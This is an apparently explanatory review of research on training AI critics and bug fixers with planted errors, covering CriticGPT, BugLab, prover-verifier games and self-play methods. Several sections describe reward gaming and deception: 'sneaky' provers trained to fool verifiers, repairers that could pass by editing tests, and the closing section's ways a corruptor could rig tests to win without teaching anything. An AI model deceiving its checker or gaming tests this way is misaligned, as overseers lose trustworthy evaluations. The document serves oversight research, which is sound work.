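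A reward model can also agree poorly with human labels and still train the better policy. Yang and colleagues' smaller reward model agreed with human labels on harmlessness only 52.4% of the time, barely better than chance. Human raters nevertheless found the policy trained with it clearly less harmful than one trained on a model's comparisons. Yang and colleagues suggest that errors or biases in the human labels may partly explain such mismatches. Either way, a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs poorly predicted the quality of the resulting policy. Better labels may also add little, since Li and colleagues found that their policy hallucinated less after DPO even when they chose the preferred captions at random.

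A developer could instead use the detector to select good outputs and train the policy to imitate them. Kim and colleagues had their reward model pick the best of four answers at each turn of a simulated conversation. A policy trained on the selected answers won 54% of comparisons with Alpaca, while one trained on unselected answers won 40%. Because the outputs stay fixed during training, the policy can't keep searching for new ways to exploit the reward model, but it can still learn any errors the reward model failed to reject.

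The experiment on mathematics also depended heavily on the experts' final answers. Answer agreement raised the policy's accuracy by 25 points, while none of the damage changed it by more than two. An essay or a research plan has no final answer to match, so a developer would have to rely on the damage alone, which the experiment did not test.

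## Do critics trained on planted errors find natural ones?

Critics trained on planted errors can find natural ones, but usually less reliably, and in some experiments they miss most of them. The most encouraging result comes from CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained mainly on code with human-inserted bugs. In the most discouraging result, small models learned to notice planted mistakes in arithmetic and Sudoku but often missed natural ones.

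### CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. In one example, a contractor replaced `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, which creates n separate empty lists, with `[[]] * n`. The new code looks equivalent but creates n references to a single list, so adding an item to one list adds it to all of them.

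OpenAI also gave the contractors an existing critic and asked them to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI didn't enforce this strictly, but the bugs still became noticeably subtler.

The same contractor then ranked four critiques of the damaged code, three by models and one based on their own description of the bug. Knowing the bug made this much easier, because they could see which critiques had found it. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the rankings, then trained the critic to score well with it. The contractors ranked critiques by overall quality, so a critique could also earn credit for finding a natural error already in the code.

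OpenAI tested CriticGPT on inserted bugs held out from training and on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and a contractor had caught during ordinary rating. On the inserted bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human reviewers more than 80% of the time. On the natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time, both over the human reviewers' and over ChatGPT's. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and spent about 50 minutes on each critique.

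CriticGPT's lead may have been smaller on natural bugs because these were easier for the human reviewers, not because CriticGPT was worse at finding them. A person had already caught every one of these bugs, which would explain why they were easier. It also means that the test provides little evidence about natural bugs nobody has noticed, which are the ones a developer would most like a critic to find.

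The most direct evidence that planted bugs helped comes from critics that McAleese and colleagues trained only on critiques of unmodified code. In an automated evaluation by GPT-4, these critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect this was because contractors disagreed more about critiques when they had no known bug to refer to, which made the reward model worse. If so, planted bugs helped largely by making human judgments more consistent, as well as by showing the critic what bugs look like.

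McAleese and colleagues found that training on planted bugs also taught the critic to leave out many types of error that were rare among those bugs. Without extra search, its critiques of natural bugs could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's, though OpenAI had also trained it with less compute. OpenAI made up for this with a search that generated 28 candidate critiques and chose among them by reward model score plus a bonus for each problem highlighted. With a larger bonus, the chosen critiques caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones.

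CriticGPT invented bugs and made trivial complaints more often than human reviewers did, though less often than ChatGPT. Contractors who started from one of CriticGPT's critiques often deleted some of the comments. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own but contained fewer invented bugs, and other contractors preferred them to those of unassisted reviewers 60% of the time.

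McAleese and colleagues had less success with a harder experiment. They collected pairs of solutions to difficult programming problems, where one solution passed all the tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. Critiques from an early version of the critic improved their accuracy slightly, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and Leike described the verdict as a "resounding maybe". The researchers had sampled many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, while the critic had only one attempt at each. This setup is arguably closer to the case that matters, because errors from a strongly optimised policy have also survived a lot of selection.

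The critic trained only on errors that someone could point out in one place. OpenAI acknowledged that real mistakes sometimes spread across many parts of an answer. Software testers have the same difficulty, because small edits rarely reproduce bugs caused by a mistaken algorithm.

### Planted flaws as a test of evaluators

A forerunner of CriticGPT used planted flaws for testing. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes how William Saunders and colleagues trained models to write critiques of summaries, then showed human evaluators eight critiques of each summary. People had written some of the summaries to be deliberately misleading. For these, the critiques raised the share of cases in which evaluators spotted the intended flaw from 27% to 45%. For summaries written by a model, evaluators with critiques found 50% more flaws than those without. The measures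 are too different to compare the size of the two gains, but critiques helped evaluators find both planted and natural flaws.

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) proposed a general version of this test and credited the idea to a colleague. An experimenter takes a model's response to a real request and makes a second version with a planted flaw. Each evaluator sees one of the two versions, chosen at random, and looks for a flaw. Only some evaluators get help from an AI critic, so the difference in performance between the two groups measures how much the critic helps.

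An audience member objected that evaluators might detect signs of editing instead of the flaw. Leike agreed that this could be hard to rule out, and added that an AI assistant might recognise the kind of flaw that an AI system tends to plant. One control is to include harmless edits, as Li and colleagues did to check whether their reward models penalised captions just for being edited. Another is to train classifiers to tell edited code from unedited code, as McAleese and colleagues did. Small models did poorly at this, so the edits evidently left no obvious traces.

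### Missing natural mistakes

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) tested whether planted errors could teach a model to correct itself as it worked. The experiments used three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and two tasks, multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4-by-4 sudokus.

In 80% of the training solutions, every step was right. In the rest, a program chose between one and four correct steps and inserted before each one a wrong step and a statement that the model had made a mistake. For example, a solution might give 9,872 + 86,380 as 106,252, followed by the statement and the right answer, 96,252. The models were trained to predict the statement and the correction, but not the wrong step.

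To make the errors realistic, the researchers trained comparison models on clean solutions, studied their mistakes and wrote a program to make similar ones, such as failing to carry a digit. To check the multiplication errors, they collected 100 faulty solutions and had the program generate 10,000 wrong versions of each mistaken step. At least one version matched the actual mistake exactly in 95% to 99% of cases, depending on the model.

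Wu and colleagues then cut solutions off just after the first error and had the trained models continue them. The natural errors came from the comparison models, which had the same starting point but trained only on clean solutions.

| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

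Even when a model recognised an error, it often failed to fix it. On multiplication, Qwen corrected 99% of the planted errors but only 40% of the natural ones. In a quarter of its failures on natural errors, it repeated the original mistake. The training raised accuracy on multiplication by less than 5 percentage points. On Sudoku, it raised accuracy by about 10 points for Qwen and Llama but not at all for Gemma.

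The models missed natural errors that closely resembled the planted ones, probably because the two kinds occurred in different places. Suppose a model checks each step by redoing it and comparing the answers. It gets 95% of steps right and makes the same mistake every time on the other 5%. If a program plants errors at random steps, this check catches at least 95% of them. But all the model's natural errors are in the other 5% of steps, where redoing the work gives the same wrong answer, so the check catches none of them. Planted errors can therefore be much easier to detect than natural ones, even when the two look identical.

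This would also explain why the models repeated their mistakes. Wu and colleagues likewise suggest that the models' errors depend on context, and that a model may learn to check a step without learning to use that check to find a different answer.

The Sudoku result is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues measured how well the planted errors matched the natural ones only for multiplication, so part of the fall from 94% to 8% may come from a poor match. They chose Sudoku because a move is easier to check than to find, but some of the errors broke no visible rule and were wrong only because the puzzle didn't yet justify the move. All the models were very small by current standards, and larger ones might transfer the skill better.

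### When training on mistakes helped

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, got much better results with similar data. They used program-generated word problems in which each quantity depends on others. A typical mistake is to start computing a quantity before all the quantities it depends on are known. The program inserted these false starts into correct solutions, each followed by a marker that withdrew it and then a valid step.

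Models trained on these solutions from the beginning became more accurate. On one set of the hardest problems, accuracy rose from 78% to 94% when the program inserted a false start before about half of the steps. The model trained with false starts did so despite seeing fewer problems, since both models trained on the same amount of text. The models didn't pick up a habit of making mistakes. Those trained with false starts at 20% of steps withdrew fewer than 0.3 steps per problem on average.

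The amount of training may be one reason for the different outcome. Wu and colleagues took finished models and trained them for 10,000 steps on four examples at a time. When Ye and colleagues added false starts only after a model had finished its main training, LoRA, a method that adjusts relatively few parameters, produced no significant improvement and made some models worse. Adjusting all the parameters worked, but it took as much text as the original training.

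The kind of error probably mattered too. Ye and colleagues suggest that a model can detect a false start when it moves from naming a quantity to calculating it, because an input is missing. This check differs from the reasoning that produced the mistake, whereas checking a multiplication step may just mean repeating the calculation that went wrong.

The studies also measured different things. Ye and colleagues mainly report how often the final answer was right. Each withdrawn step also gives the model an example of a step that is not yet possible, so some of the improvement could come from making fewer mistakes rather than correcting more of them.

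Ye and colleagues trained a small detector on the internal state of a model that had seen only correct solutions. The detector was 99% accurate at telling whether a quantity was ready to compute. But when the model had just mistakenly chosen a quantity that wasn't ready, the detector recognised this only about 60% of the time. Using such a detector to decide when to redo a step raised the model's accuracy from 78% to only about 80%.

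Ye and colleagues also tried a corruptor that needed no understanding of the problem. It inserted the opening words of a later solution step as a false start. Some of these false starts weren't mistakes, because the later step was already possible, so they resemble neutral edits labeled as errors.

| Share of steps with a false start | Average accuracy, real mistakes | Average accuracy, random later steps |
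|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| 10% | 94.9% | 95.5% |
| 20% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 74.6% |

In small amounts, the blind edits worked as well as real mistakes, but at 50% they did serious harm, perhaps because the model saw valid steps withdrawn so often. A developer who can't tell neutral edits from damage therefore has reason to use such data sparingly.

### Planted and real bugs in code

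Bug detection allows a larger test because programmers leave a record of the bugs they fix. *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair* (Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt, 2021) introduces BugLab, a method in which one model plants bugs in working code and another learns to locate and repair them. The first model chooses from a fixed list of edits, such as replacing a comparison operator, using the wrong variable or swapping two arguments.

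The researchers tested their detectors on randomly planted bugs and on 2,374 real bugs from Python packages. The best detector located the real bugs much less often than the planted ones. Bug types that the corruptor couldn't make can't explain this difference, because the researchers included a real bug only if one of the edits on their list could have produced it.

| Type of bug | Planted bugs located | Real bugs located |
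|---|---|---|
| Wrong assignment operator, such as `=` for `+=` | 96.1% | 20.0% |
| Swapped arguments | 85.0% | 33.2% |
| Wrong variable | 84.9% | 35.3% |
| Wrong comparison operator | 83.9% | 33.7% |
| Wrong constant | 71.7% | 21.6% |

Across all bug types, the detector was right 81.1% of the time on the planted test set, which also included some unmodified functions, and 33.5% of the time on the real bugs. Selection probably explains part of the gap. Allamanis and colleagues suspect that programmers catch most such bugs when they first run their code, so the public record contains the ones they missed. A reversed sign in `largest`, for example, would rarely go unnoticed long enough to enter the collection.

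Better results on planted bugs also did not always mean better results on real ones. Planting new random bugs throughout training, instead of using a fixed set, raised the share of correct locations on the planted test set from 73.6% to 79.6%, but the share on real bugs fell slightly, from 28.4% to 27.0%. Letting a model choose which bugs to plant raised the share on real bugs to 31.3%, though Allamanis and colleagues note that the chosen bugs were hard to find but not necessarily realistic.

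The researchers then ran their best detector on popular Python packages and examined 1,000 of its warnings. Only 19 were real bugs. Some of the false alarms apparently came from training edits that didn't change what the code did. For example, Python's `find` function returns −1 when it finds nothing and never returns a lower number, so `x.find(y) <= -1` and `x.find(y) == -1` always give the same result. The bug-planting model could replace one with the other and label the result a bug, and the detector then suggested changing correct code. Many other false alarms involved constants, such as the number of times a program retries a network request, where several values would be fine.

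*On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) separated two reasons for failures like this. Its detector, trained to recognise when a program used the wrong variable, was almost perfect on planted bugs. When real bugs replaced the planted ones in the test, precision (the share of warnings that are right) dropped by 7% and recall (the share of bugs found) dropped by 56%. Precision then fell to 3% when a large amount of correct code was added to make the proportion of bugs realistic. The detector therefore missed bugs mainly because the real ones were unfamiliar, and raised false alarms mainly because bugs were rare.

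Their solution was to keep the planted bugs but add a second stage of training. For wrong variables, the first stage used about 147,000 functions with planted bugs and the same number without. The second used 626 real bugs and about 119,000 correct functions. He and colleagues report that detectors did worse when they skipped either stage or mixed the two together. So planted bugs were useful preparation, much like the web text that Fan and colleagues used before training on human labels. But the second stage depends on real bugs that someone has already found and fixed.

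### Errors made by accident

A developer can also get realistic errors by giving a model a difficult task and waiting for it to fail. *BugPilot* (2025) compares this approach with deliberate damage, using Claude Sonnet 4 as an agent on an existing codebase for both. To produce deliberate bugs, the model was told to introduce a bug and confirm that it broke something. To produce accidental ones, it was told to add a new feature, and any addition that broke an existing test counted as a bug.

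Both kinds of bug were harder for the three models tested to fix than bugs from two earlier collections, SWE-Smith and R2E-Gym, and the accidental ones were the hardest for all three. The paper argues that accidental bugs are also more likely to resemble natural ones, since real bugs often appear when someone changes existing code to add a feature. That is plausible, but difficulty alone doesn't establish it, because unrealistic bugs can also be hard to fix.

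A bug introduced by accident while adding a feature still comes with a working earlier version, so the two versions form a preference pair. But the feature may change many lines, so the pair doesn't show exactly where the fault is. Detecting the bug also requires a test. If an agent tried to improve a philosophical essay and accidentally weakened the argument, no test would fail, and a judge would have to notice. Deliberate damage removes the need for a judge to notice the fault.

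### When flaws are rare

Training on pairs of clean and damaged outputs gives a critic equal numbers of each. A good policy's outputs are mostly sound, so a much larger share of the critic's warnings are false alarms than a balanced test suggests.

Suppose that 2% of outputs are flawed, and that a critic detects 90% of flawed outputs but also raises a false alarm on 10% of sound ones. Among 1,000 outputs, 20 are flawed, and the critic flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 sound outputs. Only 18 of its 116 warnings are right, a precision of about 16%. In general,

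precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of outputs that are flawed, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

| Share flawed (π) | Detection rate (d) | False-alarm rate (f) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 2% | 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 2% | 100% | 10% | 17% |
| 2% | 90% | 2% | 48% |
| 2% | 40% | 10% | 8% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 90% | 10% | 0.4% |

Detecting every flaw would barely improve precision, while cutting false alarms from 10% to 2% would triple it. The row with a 40% detection rate shows what happens if the critic finds natural errors less often than planted ones. The last row uses a rate that He and colleagues cite for real code, about one buggy program for every 2,000 correct ones.

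A critic that reports probabilities needs a similar correction. If it learned from equal numbers of clean and damaged outputs, and it gives an output a 90% chance of being flawed, that is odds of 9 to 1. When only 2% of the policy's outputs are flawed, a developer should multiply those odds by 2/98, which gives 18 to 98, or a probability of about 16% again. This correction works only if the planted errors resemble the natural ones and the developer knows how often the policy makes errors.

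Planted errors are also much better for estimating d than f. To estimate f, someone has to check whether each warning on an output with no planted error is a false alarm or points to a natural error.

McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which wasn't code. When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. So the critic found many errors that people had missed, in a field it hadn't trained on, although most of its reports didn't lead to a substantially lower rating.

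How much false alarms matter depends on how the developer uses the critic. A person who reads the warnings can dismiss the false ones, though this takes some time. If each warning instead subtracts a fixed penalty from the policy's reward, 98 of the 116 penalties in the example fall on sound outputs, and the policy may learn to avoid whatever triggers them. The problem is smaller when the critic only ranks several outputs for the same task, because then only the order of its scores matters.

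### What separates the successes from the failures?

The experiments suggest that making planted errors look natural isn't enough to train critics to find natural ones reliably. Wu and colleagues reproduced almost all of their models' multiplication errors exactly, and Allamanis and colleagues used the same types of edit that had caused the real bugs, but in both cases detection still fell sharply on natural errors. Software testers had already found that most real faults are coupled to some mutant, but this only tells us which faults a corruptor can imitate, not whether a model will learn to recognise them elsewhere.

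The critic's prior knowledge seems to matter more. Even without training as a critic, ChatGPT caught many more inserted bugs than the human reviewers. CriticGPT's training could therefore build on plenty of existing knowledge, while BugLab's detectors had to learn most of what they knew about bugs from the planted ones. Training on planted errors may work better for getting a model to report flaws it can already recognise than for teaching it to recognise new ones.

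There is some evidence that models know about flaws they don't report. In experiments on summaries, OpenAI found that models were better at telling whether their own answers were flawed than at explaining the flaw. But critics can also catch bugs that a classifier misses. McAleese and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise damaged code, and in the 10% of cases where it was most confidently wrong, their critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

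If this explanation is right, planted errors will help least where the policy errs because it lacks some knowledge and the critic lacks it too. The model that checks its work by repeating it is an extreme case. To catch these errors, a critic would need a different way of checking, extra information or more time than the policy had. Making the planted errors harder to find may not be enough, since BugLab's hard-to-find bugs improved detection of real ones only modestly. Later methods such as SPC, a critic trained by self-play, go much further in making planted errors harder.

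The source of the labels probably matters too. CriticGPT was trained on people's comparisons of whole critiques, which could reward it for finding a natural error and penalize it for inventing one. Wu and colleagues and the BugLab team trained their models to reproduce a record of what the corruptor changed, which leaves out natural errors. He and colleagues added a second stage of training on real bugs that programmers had fixed. None of the clear successes on natural errors in code relied on planted errors alone.

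These explanations are tentative, because the studies also differ in model size, task and amount of training. A better test would be to train copies of one model on different kinds of planted error, then compare how well they find natural errors that experts have already located. Collections of such errors are expensive to make, but a few exist.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five datasets of long solutions with expert annotations, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. In the medical set, language models made all the errors naturally, and 160 of the 222 usable solutions are flawed. In the science set, experts wrote the flawed solutions deliberately. The researchers acknowledge that introduced flaws are partly artificial and may differ from the errors models make in a real oversight system.

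They scored models separately on recognising that a solution was flawed and on identifying the error. The two scores can rank models differently. On the science set, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but worse at explaining what was wrong. A critic could do well on the easier task of recognising flawed solutions by detecting general signs of poor work, or signs of editing if the errors were planted.

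The hardest set contains flawed arguments that still reach the right verdict about whether a program works. The best model identified the error in only 40% of them, compared with 26% for the human baseline. Human experts also agreed less often about these arguments, so part of the difficulty may lie in the annotations. Another language model graded whether each answer matched the experts' description, which could favour some styles of explanation.

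A developer could use these datasets to test a model as a critic before and after training it on planted errors. Both tests should use the same set, such as the natural errors in medicine, because a critic that does better on planted errors in science than on natural errors in medicine may just know more about science than medicine.

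## What happens when the corruptor and the critic train against each other?

A critic trained long enough on one kind of damage learns to catch nearly all of it, and then gains very little from more examples. Developers can respond by training the corruptor too, rewarding it when the critic misses its errors. In mathematics and programming, this approach has produced better critics and models that are better at repairing code. But a corruptor can also learn to earn rewards in ways that don't help the critic improve, and the clearest successes used an external check to confirm that each change did damage.

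### Why fixed damage becomes too easy

Suppose a critic catches 99% of a corruptor's errors and judges each damaged output four times during training. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, scores each attempt against its group's average, so a group provides no training signal if every attempt gets the same reward. All four verdicts are right about 96% of the time (0.99^4), so only about one damaged output in 25 still gives the critic a training signal.

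In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) had one model set theorem-proving practice problems for another. When they stopped training the problem-setter, the solver quickly learned all it could from the problems. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) similarly criticizes most bug-generation methods for not adapting to how well the model being trained is doing.

An adaptive corruptor changes its errors as the critic improves. But if it is trained only to get changes past the critic, it can succeed by making neutral edits, which the critic correctly accepts. Something other than the critic must therefore determine whether a change did damage.

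### Prover-verifier games

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) ran an early version of this contest for language models in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier, so that the prover's solutions to grade-school maths problems would be easy for people to check. They prompted the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". The helpful prover earned a high reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that it scored highly.

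The researchers used the known answer to each problem as the external check. If a sneaky solution reached the right answer by accident, they still labelled it correct in the verifier's training data, so the labels didn't depend on the prover following its instructions. In each round, they trained a new verifier on solutions from the earlier provers, then trained a new prover against it.

Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones had subtler flaws. The prover also needed more training each round to fool the verifier. Contractors who had 45 seconds per solution also found the later sneaky solutions harder to judge, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study had design flaws. They suggest that a sneaky prover could supply damaged outputs for training critics. However, the prover writes a whole solution instead of altering a correct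 one, so there is no record of where the flaw is.

The game worked similarly when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but training became unstable at a ten-thousandth. When the two models were the same size, the verifier stopped becoming harder to fool, possibly because the prover could predict its mistakes. This is discouraging for anyone who wants a critic to keep up with a policy of equal ability, though poorly chosen training settings could also explain the result.

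One version of the reward put giving a right or wrong answer, as the role required, ahead of being convincing. It worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles developed different styles, so the verifier could recognise the role without finding the error. Li and colleagues' reward model had the same problem when it learned to recognise human captions.

The helpful prover became easier to check but solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the figures as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model. Kim and Lee avoided this loss by training one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions to be easier to check. In their own experiment, the rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time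 and the originals 57.0%, compared with 22.3% for the ordinary game. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

### Self-Play Critic

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, short for Self-Play Critic, moved the contest from whole solutions to single steps, so the location of each error is known. One game works as follows:

1. A language model called the solver writes solutions to a maths problem. The researchers take one that reaches the right answer and pick a step at random.
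2. The corruptor chooses one of five types of error, such as a miscalculation or a misread condition, and rewrites the step to include it.
3. The solver finishes the solution several times from the original step and several times from the changed one. The change counts as an error only if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the changed version.
4. The critic reads the solution as far as the changed step, writes a short critique and gives a verdict. If it catches the error, it gets a reward of 1 and the corruptor gets −1. If it misses the error, the rewards are the other way round.

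The critic also judges unchanged steps from correct solutions, so it can't win by rejecting everything.

The method needed human labels to get started. Both players began as copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and first trained on PRM800K, a collection of mathematical steps that people had marked as right or wrong. The corruptor learned to introduce errors from pairs of right and wrong steps. The critic learned from about 21,800 critiques written by other models and filtered to those whose verdict matched the human label. The later games needed no new human labels, but they did need problems with known answers to check whether the solver had succeeded.

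The test in the third step measures how a change affects the solver, which can differ from whether the step is wrong. Suppose the solver makes four attempts from each version. If a harmless rewording leaves its chance of success at 75%, all four attempts fail only 0.4% of the time (0.25^4). But if the rewording is correct but confusing and the chance drops to 25%, all four fail 32% of the time, and a correct step enters the data labeled as an error. The test also discards any real error that the solver would correct.

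#### Did the critic get better at finding natural errors?

Chen and colleagues tested the critic on ProcessBench, a collection of solutions by 12 language models in which people had located the errors. Nobody planted these errors, so the test measures whether training on planted errors carried over to natural ones. On equal numbers of right and wrong steps, the critic's accuracy rose from 70.8% before the games to 76.8% after one round and 77.7% after two. The reasoning model that had drafted the critiques for the critic's initial training scored 75.2%.

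Results on two other collections show where some of the improvement came from. The long solutions in DeltaBench come from reasoning models, which write in a different style from the solvers used in training.

| Test set | Stage | Wrong steps caught | Right steps accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | Before the games | 74.2% | 67.8% |
| PRM800K | After two rounds | 76.9% | 74.8% |
| DeltaBench | Before the games | 64.0% | 45.9% |
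| DeltaBench | After two rounds | 52.8% | 68.2% |

On both sets, the critic improved mainly by raising fewer false alarms. On DeltaBench it caught fewer errors than before. This is slightly odd, since the contest was meant to teach the critic to spot hidden errors, but it is useful because false alarms lower a critic's precision most when flaws are rare.

The critic could also help a larger model. When it checked each step by a 32-billion-parameter solver, and the solver retried any step it rejected, the solver's accuracy on 500 competition problems rose from 78.0% to 83.0%. Taking the most common of five answers without the critic gave 82.0%, and combining the two methods gave 85.2%.

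#### Keeping the players balanced

Training on the second round of games at first reduced the critic's accuracy from 76.8% to 72.0%. The corruptor from the first round had won only 13.2% of its games against the improved critic. Chen and colleagues suggest that the critic overfitted and could learn little new from such uneven games.

They then had the same corruptor play the original critic, and it won 32.5% of games. Training the original critic on data from both rounds produced the final score of 77.7%. This supports the case for balance, but the gain over the first round was less than a percentage point. The critic also improved by learning from games that a weaker version of it played against the corruptor, which falls short of two players continually improving each other.

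#### Removing the solver's feedback

Chen and colleagues also trained the corruptor without penalising it for changes that fail to harm the solver. Normally, such failures make up a third of its training examples. Before the games, 21.5% of its changes passed the solver test, and after two rounds of normal training 33.6% did. When the researchers left out the failures, the share fell to 12.1% after one round.

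The corruptor also became no better at deceiving the critic. Of the changes that passed the solver test, 19.6% fooled the original critic, compared with 20.6% before any games. The solver test was still removing harmless changes from the critic's data, so the corruptor's decline made the process wasteful but didn't fill the data with wrong labels. Without the test, those harmless changes would have gone into training.

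### Self-play SWE-RL

Meta's Self-play SWE-RL uses a similar contest to train the policy itself. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) used different prompts to have one 32-billion-parameter model both plant bugs in real software projects and repair them. There, the opponent tries to fix the bug and the project's tests show whether it succeeded, so there is no critic.

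The model receives a project with its dependencies installed, but no instructions for running the tests. When it plays the corruptor, it has to explore the project and produce five files, which the researchers call a bug artifact:

- a patch that introduces the bug
- a script that runs the tests
- a list of the test files
- a program that turns the test results into a standard format
- a patch that removes or weakens tests so that they no longer reveal the bug

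The last file makes the bug resemble one that escaped a project's tests. It also serves as the task description. The repairer sees the removed tests and has to make them pass again, so nobody has to explain the bug in English. Before scoring a repair, the system restores the original test files so that the repairer can't succeed by editing the tests. It also deletes the project's version history, where the repairer could otherwise look up the original code.

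#### Checking that the bug is real

The artifact is valid if it passes a series of automatic checks. The selected tests must pass on the original code, a minimum number must fail once the bug is added, and some of those failures must disappear when the tests are weakened. The bug must also change a minimum number of files.

Inverse mutation testing then checks that every changed file contributes to the bug. It starts with the full bug, whereas ordinary mutation testing starts from working code. It restores one file at a time and runs the tests after each. If restoring a file makes no failing test pass, that file wasn't needed and the artifact is rejected.

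Suppose a bug reverses the comparison in `largest` and also renames a variable in another file. Restoring the second file changes no test result, so the check identifies the renaming as a neutral edit. But the check works on whole files, so it would miss a neutral edit in the same file as the reversed comparison. It can also reject real damage. If faults in two files each cause the same test to fail, restoring either file alone leaves the test failing, so the check mistakes both faults for neutral edits.

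#### Rewarding the right level of difficulty

The repairer gets 1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The corruptor's reward depends on s, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

- −1 if the artifact fails the checks
- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise

The model typically makes eight attempts at each bug. If two succeed, s is 0.25 and the corruptor earns 1 − 1.8 × 0.25 = 0.55.

| Successful repairs out of eight | Corruptor's reward |
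|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 0.775 |
| 2 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.1 |
| 7 | −0.575 |
| 8 | −0.8 |

The table seems to favour bugs that are almost impossible, but those would usually defeat all eight attempts and earn −0.8. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the expected reward is

1 − 1.8 [p + (1 − p)^8]

The corruptor's expected reward is highest, at about 0.37, when the repairer's chance of fixing the bug, p, is about 26%. Wei and colleagues describe the best target as around 20%. The corruptor therefore does best with bugs that are hard for the current repairer but that it can sometimes fix.

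#### Bugs from failed repairs

When a repair fails, the system can give the resulting code back to the model as a new bug to fix. Wei and colleagues call these higher-order bugs. They combine the planted error with the model's mistakes in trying to fix it, so part of the flaw is a natural, on-policy error. The tests provide the label, as they did for the accidental bugs in *BugPilot*. Wei and colleagues stop after one such step because repeating it would increasingly produce bugs that overlap with existing ones.

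#### What improved, and why?

Wei and colleagues tested the model on real software issues described in English, a format the self-play hadn't used. Its score rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. They also trained a copy of the model by reinforcement learning on the same projects, with human-written issue descriptions and tests. The self-play model scored higher than this copy on both benchmarks throughout training.

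This is strong evidence that planted bugs can replace human-written programming tasks. It doesn't show that a model can learn without human data, because people wrote the projects and their tests, and the model had already trained on a lot of human work.

The researchers then changed parts of the method to find out what mattered:

- **How the model planted bugs.** A plain request for a bug gave the worst results because the model mostly made trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Asking it to remove large pieces of code worked better. The best approach mixed such removals with bugs made by undoing past changes to the project.
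- **Whether it kept planting new bugs.** A model that only repaired bugs from earlier self-play runs did worse than one that played both roles. A model that only planted bugs got worse at solving issues.
- **Whether difficulty affected the reward.** The corruptor did almost as well when it earned 1 for any valid bug and −1 for any invalid one.

The last result is surprising because it removes the contest. Wei and colleagues suspect that the corruptor can't learn enough from a single solve rate to make better bugs. Chance also makes the rate unreliable. A bug with a true solve rate of 26% will produce one to four successes in about 88% of cases, giving rewards from 0.775 down to 0.1.

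The benefit of self-play here seems to come more from a steady supply of new, valid bugs made by the current model than from rewarding bugs that are hard to fix. The repair-only comparison doesn't settle this, because it removed both the new bugs and the practice at planting them.

### How a corruptor can win without teaching anything

In chess, a player can only keep winning against a strong opponent by playing well. Wei and colleagues argue in an appendix that planting bugs is different, because a sufficiently clever corruptor could earn its maximum reward while the repairer learned nothing.

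The simplest way for the corruptor to earn a high reward is to make the repairer's success random. If it adds a test that passes 26% of the time, whatever the code does, each repair attempt has a 26% chance of success, and the corruptor earns the best possible expected reward, 0.37. The repairer can't improve its chances, and training reinforces whatever it happened to do when the test passed.

Requiring tests to give the same result every time doesn't fully solve the problem. A test could compute a number from the text of the repaired code and pass or fail the repair based on that number. Different repairs would then pass or fail as if at random, but each would get the same result every time it was tested. The corruptor could also add an exception so that the original code always passed. Even if the corruptor couldn't change the tests, it could put the random failure in the program itself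 and make the program too confusing for the repairer to find the failure.

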